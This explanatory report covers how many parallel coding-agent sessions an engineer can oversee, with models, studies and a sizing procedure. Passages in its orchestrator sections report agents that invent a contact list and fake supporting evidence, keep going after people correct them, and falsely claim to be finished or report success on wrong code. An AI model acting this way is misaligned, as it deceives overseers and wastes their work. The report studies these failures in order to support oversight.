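In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes running his one-person software company this way. He used to carry information between sessions himself and try to remember which agent was changing which code. Now each product or area has an orchestrator that writes no code. It starts an agent in a separate worktree for each piece of work, such as a bug fix, and brings Groth the questions it can't settle. Another orchestrator supervises these orchestrators and sends him one digest each morning.

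Groth's worker agents no longer count as sessions in the fan-out calculations, because an orchestrator starts them and answers many of their questions. His workload depends on how many decisions reach him and how long each takes, so the number of agents running is a poor measure of it.

Suppose each worker runs for 20 minutes and then asks a question that takes an average of 5 minutes to answer. If an orchestrator answers four out of five questions, each worker needs the engineer only once per 100 minutes of running, and the ceiling rises from 5 workers to 100 / 5 + 1, or 21. But the orchestrator will probably answer the easy ones. If those take 2.5 minutes each and the fifth takes 15, the average is still 5, but the engineer gets only the 15-minute questions, so the ceiling is 100 / 15 + 1, or about 7.7, rather than 21.

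Groth's results show that one person can start far more work this way than by answering every agent. One of his products merged 662 pull requests in five days. If he had spent four hours a day reviewing them, he would have had less than two minutes for each. Instead, a fresh agent reviews the code, and he describes himself as the bottleneck. His totals don't measure the quality of the code. He had earlier tried the same arrangement for about a month with a different tool and model, but still had to go into individual sessions a lot. He credits the new model with the improvement.

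### What swarms suggest about commanding groups

The closest vehicle research concerns swarms, whose operators give orders to a group. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026), people in virtual reality drove a flock of 25 simulated animals into a pen. They could influence the flock only through one helper, much as a shepherd uses a dog. In one condition they steered the helper with a joystick. In the other they gave it commands, such as to circle left or drive the flock forward, and it worked out its own path from the flock's outline. People performed better and reported less workload when they gave commands.

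Each trial lasted 90 seconds, so the result is weak evidence about a full working day. But both this result and the field trials in which one person supervised over 100 vehicles support letting an intermediary handle the details.

The comparison is weaker for checking results. The operator can see the whole flock's position at a glance, and the order in which the animals enter the pen doesn't matter. Ten coding agents have no common position that an engineer can check in the same way. If nine have done their tasks well and the tenth has broken the payment system, a summary that reports 90% success would mislead the engineer.

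### Errors that pass through the orchestrator

An orchestrator can stop its workers' errors or spread them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks (including coding tasks) and ways of organising agents. Systems that merely combined the outputs of agents working in isolation amplified errors 17.2 times, while systems with a central coordinator that checked the outputs first amplified them 4.4 times.

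This is good evidence that a coordinator is better than no check at all, but not that it is better than an engineer who supervises separate sessions and checks their work. Splitting up the work didn't always help. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every arrangement with several agents did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a coordinator can make matters worse by passing one wrong premise to all its workers or by leaving a worker's correct finding out of its summary. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that an error seems more authoritative each time an agent relays it. An engineer who reads only the final summary sees a confident statement and can't tell that it began as one worker's guess.

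*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them the list did not exist.

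In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, there was evidence against the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Later agents don't reliably repair earlier mistakes, either. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested a chain in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. According to Reid and colleagues, a flawed plan at the start was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. Structured handoffs between the agents markedly improved accuracy.

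Summaries also combine the faults of several reports. If 37% of worker reports contain an unfaithful claim, and these claims occur independently, a batch of five reports has a 90% chance of including at least one. Whether the engineer learns of it depends on what the orchestrator checks. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) points out that orchestration software typically confirms that an agent followed the procedure and declared itself finished, not that the code is correct.

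A better design does not rely on the workers' own reports. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system designed to handle workers that wrongly claim to be finished, blocked or facing an impossible task. It sends every claim of completion to a separate check and looks for workers that keep reporting the same status without making progress. But checkers also make mistakes. In *OS-Symphony* (2026), a mouse cursor covered a correct change on the screen, so the checking agent raised a false alarm that misled the orchestrator.

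An orchestrator therefore raises the number of agents an engineer can keep busy much more than it raises the number whose work the engineer can vouch for.

### When intervening too early does harm

The fan-out formula assumes that an operator's attention never harms a machine's performance. Research on swarms found an exception, called neglect benevolence, in which an operator who has given a command may do better to leave the swarm alone until it has settled. Neglect time is the limit on how long a robot can go without attention, but under neglect benevolence the swarm can improve because it is left alone.

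Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots to search for targets. When the operator gave a direction, each robot's heading was off, often by tens of degrees. The robots then corrected the error by repeatedly averaging their headings with their neighbours'. Each new direction brought the errors back, so frequent commands kept the swarm from settling on a shared heading.

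In one condition, commands took 10 seconds to arrive and the display was 10 seconds out of date. People gave fewer commands than they did with no delay (17.8 on average, compared with 27.8), and the swarm stayed better connected, but they found fewer targets (16.7, compared with 19.9). With a display that predicted the robots' positions, they found 18.9, which was not significantly different from having no delay. The experiment supports the idea that waiting helps a swarm stay connected, but not that it improves the mission as a whole, because the delay also left people with old information.

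Coding agents sometimes recover from errors by themselves, although they have no headings to average. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. An engineer who interrupts at the first failed test may therefore be correcting something the agent was about to fix. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant supervising a single robot gave it 10 to 20 seconds when it got stuck because it sometimes freed itself.

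Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, come closest to testing this on AI agents. They had a small model predict when an agent was about to fail, and then either warned the agent or undid its last action. This could rescue a run that would have failed, but it could also ruin one that would have succeeded. If p is the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that it rescues and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, then:

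change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention helps only if p, the share of runs that are failing, is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it breaks. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so more than about 82% of runs had to be failing for intervention to help. About 89% were failing, and intervention raised the success rate slightly. On question-answering tasks, where agents succeeded more often, the same interventions at best made no difference and lowered one model's success rate by about 26 percentage points.

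These weren't coding tasks, and a generic warning from a small model is much less useful than an engineer's explanation of what the feature should do. Better interventions can help coding agents. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check each action before the agent carried it out, to step in only when that seemed likely to help finish the task, and to let harmless imperfections pass. This raised task completion by up to 14% on a set of 50 coding tasks.

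Coding agents thus show something similar to neglect benevolence, but for a different reason and with less benefit from waiting. A swarm's errors average out over time, while a coding agent builds more and more code on a wrong assumption. Leaving the agent alone makes sense when a test has failed and it is working on the cause, but makes little sense when it has misunderstood the task. None of these experiments had engineers interrupt the same coding run at different moments, so they don't show how long to wait. Even for a swarm, according to *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), calculating the time takes a complex algorithm and knowledge of how quickly the swarm would settle after a command at each possible moment.

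So a second or third session might improve the first by keeping the engineer from interfering with it. The fan-out formula can't represent that benefit.

### The seven assumptions compared

| Assumption in most vehicle models | Coding sessions | Effect on the workable number |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting is costly and may lose the vehicle | A waiting session usually only idles | Raises it, except for urgent or live work |
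| The display shows when a vehicle has stopped or failed | An agent can report success on wrong code | Lowers it |
| Lost vehicles and fired weapons are gone for good | The engineer can discard edits, but not actions on live systems | Raises it for isolated work only |
| Vehicles are identical and independent | Tasks differ and share code | Usually lowers it |
| Trained operators work for minutes | Engineers work all day, on projects they know | Unclear: fatigue lowers it, familiarity raises it |
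| The automation stays the same | Agents change every few months | Usually raises it over time, and makes old measurements unreliable |
| One person deals with each vehicle | An orchestrator can direct and check other agents | Raises the number running much more than the number the engineer can vouch for |

### Are the vehicle limits obsolete or optimistic?

One could conclude from this that the vehicle limits describe old robots and have no bearing on coding agents. The best team size in the maze experiment, four to six, reflects the fact that its robots went less than a minute between visits from the operator. A coding agent may run for much longer, loses little by waiting and can often start again from a clean copy. If answering its questions becomes the bottleneck, another agent can answer some of them. Vehicle researchers also stopped counting individual machines once operators could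 command groups.

The opposite conclusion is that the vehicle limits are too high for coding agents. The experimenters chose the goals, put every robot on one map and counted success as soon as it happened. Nobody had to maintain the result. Even so, people with eight robots lost more of them than people with four and were worse at choosing which one to help. An engineer has to work out what success means for each task, often can't see a failure until review, and must supervise all day. Longer agent runs don't make this easier, and an orchestrator puts another summary between the engineer and the code.

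The first argument is right about keeping agents busy, since nothing in the vehicle research implies that an engineer can't have 20 agents running. The second is right about judging their work, because the vehicle experiments mostly left that out or made it easy. Which argument matters more depends on what the engineer is responsible for. The vehicle limits are probably far too low for agents that are making a throwaway prototype or converting files in a way that a test can check completely. But even four sessions may be too many if the agents are changing how a company charges its customers and the engineer must be able to explain every change.

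## Choosing a number of sessions and revising it

After about a week of logging, an engineer can use the earlier calculations to choose a starting number of sessions. From then on, the count of finished and accepted changes is better evidence than the formulas.

### The procedure

1. Log a week of ordinary work with at least two sessions open. Record when each agent stops and when the engineer opens the session and replies. For each review, record the start, the approval and the number of changed lines.
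2. For each kind of task, such as bug fixes or refactoring, calculate the average running time, attention per visit and switching cost.
3. Use the repairer model to find the number of sessions that keeps the engineer busy about 70% of the time, the level above which operators in the missile experiment did worse.
4. Work out how many changes the engineer can review in a day, and convert that to sessions with Little's law.
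5. Start with the smaller of the two numbers.
6. Add or remove one session at a time, and compare how many changes the team accepts and keeps.

The log doesn't directly record the time lost to switching between sessions, but an engineer can estimate it by comparing replies made while staying in a session with replies made after working in another. If the first kind takes 5 minutes and the second takes 8, switching adds about 3 minutes. This will be an overestimate if engineers tend to return to harder questions than the ones they answer on the spot.

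The repairer model needs only the ratio of attention (including switching) to running time:

| Attention per run | Running time | Ratio | Sessions nearest 70% | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 min | 80 min | 0.1 | 9 | 73% |
| 8 min | 40 min | 0.2 | 5 | 72% |
| 5 min | 20 min | 0.25 | 4 | 69% |
| 8 min | 20 min | 0.4 | 3 | 72% |
| 8 min | 10 min | 0.8 | 2 | 74% |

In the example of 20-minute runs and 5-minute replies, the simple ratio gives five sessions and the utilization rule gives four. With 3 minutes of switching per visit, the utilization rule gives about three.

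Developers interviewed by Long and colleagues also most often ran three sessions, but this agreement does not validate the model, because the times in the example are invented. In the table, runs of 10 minutes give two sessions and runs of 40 minutes give five.

### Including review

In the earlier example, an engineer with time to review eight changes a day could keep only 1.5 sessions going on average, fewer than three.

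Replies and reviews also compete for the same working day, so an engineer near both limits should count them together. Suppose each change takes three 20-minute runs, three visits of 8 minutes and one 30-minute review. That is 54 minutes of attention for 60 minutes of running, a ratio of 0.9. In the repairer model:

| Sessions | Utilization, including review | Changes merged per 8-hour day |
|---|---|---|
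| 1 | 47% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 77% | 6.9 |
| 3 | 92% | 8.2 |

These figures are approximate, because reviews and replies differ in length more systematically than the model assumes. They still suggest starting with two sessions, since a third would add about one change a day and use up most of the engineer's remaining time.

A team can remove the review limit by deciding not to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." It also says that when a team keeps human review but produces more changes than its reviewers can handle, tired reviewers may skim or skip changes.

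### Testing one more session

In the example, two sessions would produce about 34 merged changes in a five-day week and three would produce 41. If the weekly count varies as much as random, independent events do, its standard deviation is about 6, so one week at each setting can't reliably show which is better. Alternating between two and three sessions for several weeks is a fairer test, since it spreads easy and hard weeks across both settings. Changing to a new model halfway through may still make the comparison unreliable.

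The count should include only changes that nobody has had to undo or repair within, say, two weeks. Engineers can still raise the count by choosing easy tasks. He et al., whose company doubled its merged pull requests, warn against relying on output alone. They advise setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may merge without human involvement.

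### Signs of too many sessions

Some signs appear in the log well before the number of accepted changes falls. The thresholds below are rules of thumb.

| Sign | What the log shows | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered questions | Agents stopped while the engineer was in no other session, or questions still open at the end of the day | Meetings and breaks |
| Slower first replies | A growing gap between an agent stopping and the engineer opening its session | Harder tasks elsewhere |
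| Approvals faster than reading | More than 40 changed lines per minute of review | The engineer read the code earlier, or a program generated it |
| Lost branches | No commit, merge or deletion for a week | Work deliberately on hold |
| Rework after merging | Reversals, or repairs to the same code within two weeks | New requirements |

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Among those that drew a review or comment, the median time to merge was 2.2 hours. Someone may have read the code in the fast ones before the agent opened the pull request, so the log should include time spent reading code during the session.

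Command approvals need a separate count, because a command may leave no trace in the finished code. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A rising share of automatic approvals is therefore poor evidence that an engineer is ready for another session.

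Losing track of a branch wastes time even when the code is fine. In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* (2026), Rémy Duthu, an engineer at the software company Mergify, recalls finishing a feature, closing the session and needing it again a day later when the reviews arrived. He had forty terminal tabs open, and the work was in a worktree of a different repository, under a session he had never renamed. He says he has lost hours this way.

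Rework is the slowest sign to appear and may not appear at all, even when a smaller share of changes gets a written review, as He and colleagues found. A team that waits for rework before reducing its sessions may already have merged months of code that nobody examined closely.

### Signs of too few

An engineer probably has room for another session if all the agents are often running at once with no reply or review waiting. Utilization well below 70% also suggests this, unless it is low because the engineer hasn't noticed agents' questions.

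An engineer with high utilization may still have spare capacity, because they may be micromanaging, as the operators with two robots did. Watching the agents less for a few days, without opening another session, would show whether the time spent micromanaging was useful.

### Five practices and what they change

An engineer can add sessions more easily after reducing the attention each one takes. Long and colleagues grouped the habits of the developers they interviewed into five practices, which they call PILOT. Each practice affects a different part of the calculation.

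| Practice | What the engineer does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Defines the task, its limits and its tests before starting | Longer runs |
| Isolate | Gives agents separate files and worktrees | Less coordination |
| Log | Keeps a record of decisions and results | Shorter replies and switches |
| Observe | Keeps the state of every agent in view | Fewer unnoticed waits |
| Triage | Chooses which agent to answer first | Which session waits, and for how long |

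### Planning for longer runs

An agent with a fuller specification has fewer reasons to stop. The programmer Adron Hall writes down what counts as finished for each run. His *Long-running coding agents* (2026) gives "Improve the billing service" as an example of a task with no defined end. A better task is to add a check for duplicate charges, show the test for it and stop before changing the database's structure. Nine of the 14 developers in the PILOT interviews had written reusable instructions so they didn't have to explain their preferences every time.

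The evidence that specifications help is correlational. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports that bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the repositories with the best specifications and 20.4% in those with the worst. Careful teams may write both better specifications and better code, and a lower share of bug fixes doesn't prove that the agents asked fewer questions. Writing a specification also takes the engineer's attention, which can cancel the gain from a longer run.

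Tests lengthen runs by letting the agent find its own mistakes. Practitioners in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) recommend making agents prove that their changes work, but some of them find that agents write poor tests. Two benchmarks support that complaint:

- *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, build checks from written specifications. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. False alarms came from checks that demanded more than the specification did.
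- In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), researchers repeatedly clarified the specifications they gave to agents. More of the agents' tests became valid, but the share of deliberately planted bugs that the tests caught remained low.

So a bad test could keep an agent "fixing" correct code for an hour. The engineer should at least read the tests before relying on them for longer runs.

Long runs also need a way to end early. Hall sets tripwires for elapsed time, files touched and approaches tried. He would let an agent spend 20 minutes on a slow test but stop one that had spent that long alternating between two incompatible solutions. If nobody can review a run without replaying its whole transcript, he asks for a summary of the verified facts and starts a new session from it.

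Intermediate reviews can be worth the extra time. In a trial on eight code libraries, *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* reports a pass rate of 60.2% when a manager agent reviewed every round of work and 55.1% when the worker agents checked their own work. The reviews lengthened the runtime from 2,244 seconds to 3,689. An engineer who removes reviews to make room for another session may lose some quality.

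### Keeping logs and summaries

Seven of the 14 interviewees kept text files of what their agents had decided and done. These files make it faster to get back into a session, and the next agent can read them too. People who used ParallelPilot rated the disruption from switching at 2.69 out of 7, against 4.50 without it. That rating covers the whole tool, not just its logs, which participants found less useful than its dashboard (5.09 against 6.88).

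The drawback is that people learn from bookkeeping. Two participants said that checking each session by hand had helped them remember what its agent was doing. Another said that with the tool they paid less attention to individual agents and more to overall progress. Paying less attention to each agent saves time, except when an agent needs a correction that depends on the details of its work.

A log also repeats the agent's mistakes. Hall wants each checkpoint to include the commands the agent ran and their output, because the agent's confidence is not evidence that it is right. The engineer can then check a claim in a minute or two without rereading the session.

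Practitioners disagree on whether to return to an old session. Duthu keeps each one pinned to the top of his list until the team has merged and deployed its code, because the agent still has the context when a late review comes in. Hall prefers a new session with a short handoff, because in long conversations agents start treating their own earlier guesses as facts. It seems reasonable to return to the old session for a small correction to a short task, and to start a new one for a long task that changed direction several times.

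### Noticing agents and choosing which to answer

Ten of the 14 interviewees arranged their screens to see every session at a glance, but they still missed updates while looking away. A dashboard or alert helps most with missed updates, though people in the ParallelPilot experiment did not feel significantly more in control.

The interviewees usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. A finished agent can usually wait, but a question is more urgent if another task depends on the answer. Otherwise, it makes sense to answer the quickest question first. If one reply takes 1 minute and another takes 15, answering the short one first delays the other agent by 1 minute, while starting with the long one causes a 15-minute delay. This order can leave difficult questions waiting all day, so the engineer needs to set aside time for them.

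Duthu says his limit is now the number of sessions that need him within the same five minutes, which he says is almost never more than two. The number depends on his agents running for a long time between stops. Ten agents that each stopped every 20 minutes would together stop about 2.5 times in five minutes.

Alerts can backfire by causing more switches. If an engineer responds to every sound, a notice that one agent has finished a documentation change can interrupt a security review. People also pay less attention to repeated warnings, according to research that *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turned off all permission prompts rather than answer hundreds per session. Limiting alerts to questions and errors, and leaving the rest on a list, is safer. Forecasts of future conflicts should also be used sparingly,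 because those in the drone experiment led operators to rearrange the schedule while drones waited.

### Keeping tasks apart

Overlap between tasks grows quickly with the number of sessions. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) tried merging pairs of agent-written pull requests that were open at the same time. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of pairs from the same coding agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. At the lower rate, three sessions (3 pairs) would average 0.6 conflicting pairs, and five sessions (10 pairs) would average 2.

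An engineer who merges every day and chooses separate tasks should see fewer conflicts than this. But the study counted only conflicts that Git detects, so it missed branches that merge cleanly and then fail. In about 42% of the conflicts, one agent had deleted a file that the other had changed, or both had created the same new file. The engineer can prevent many of these by deciding beforehand which agent may create, move or delete which files.

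Hall keeps this information in a table with each task's owner, branch, files or interfaces, latest checkpoint and next decision. He also limits how many agents may write code at once, and lets agents that only investigate or review run alongside them.

*Claim Plane* (2026) points out that worktrees alone don't show that two planned changes are compatible. Splitting the work too finely also causes trouble. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, where a program managed the agents, four worker agents did better than two on Commit0-Lite, but eight did worse, partly because of the extra merging.

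### Reviewing in batches

Reviewing related changes together reduces switching, because the engineer has to recall the relevant part of the program only once. If recalling it takes 3 minutes, reviewing four related changes in a row saves a modest 9 minutes over about two hours. The argument for batching is based mostly on experience. Strategize Your Career's *Faster AI Is Fragmenting Your Attention* recommends letting many agents work at once while the engineer handles one piece of work at a time.

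Batching causes problems when changes wait so long that they conflict with newer code, or when the batch is too large to review carefully, so the newsletter also recommends limiting the queue. An engineer who can review eight changes a day might hold off on new tasks once four changes are waiting.

For a team, the queue has to include the work that colleagues must review. Duthu closed around thirty issues in three weeks, many of them chores that had never been important enough to do. He admits that he reduced his own effort partly by adding to his teammates' reviewing work, and wonders whether all the chores deserved his teammates' attention. A team lead who sets the number of sessions for each engineer separately would miss this added work.

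### Tasks to do alone

Hall would do two tasks one after the other if both change the same interface, deployment settings or sequence of database changes, even when they use different files. He also advises against splitting a small edit among several agents, because the handoff can take longer than the edit.

An engineer should give full attention to an urgent repair to a live system and to code that they must later be able to explain in detail.

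Exploratory work often leaves no time for a second session. If the agent runs for 2 minutes between questions and the engineer takes 5 minutes to answer each one, that session alone keeps the engineer busy 71% of the time. Once the engineer has made the main design decisions, the agent may run long enough between questions for the engineer to supervise other sessions. Until then, another agent can research the next task, as long as its report can wait.
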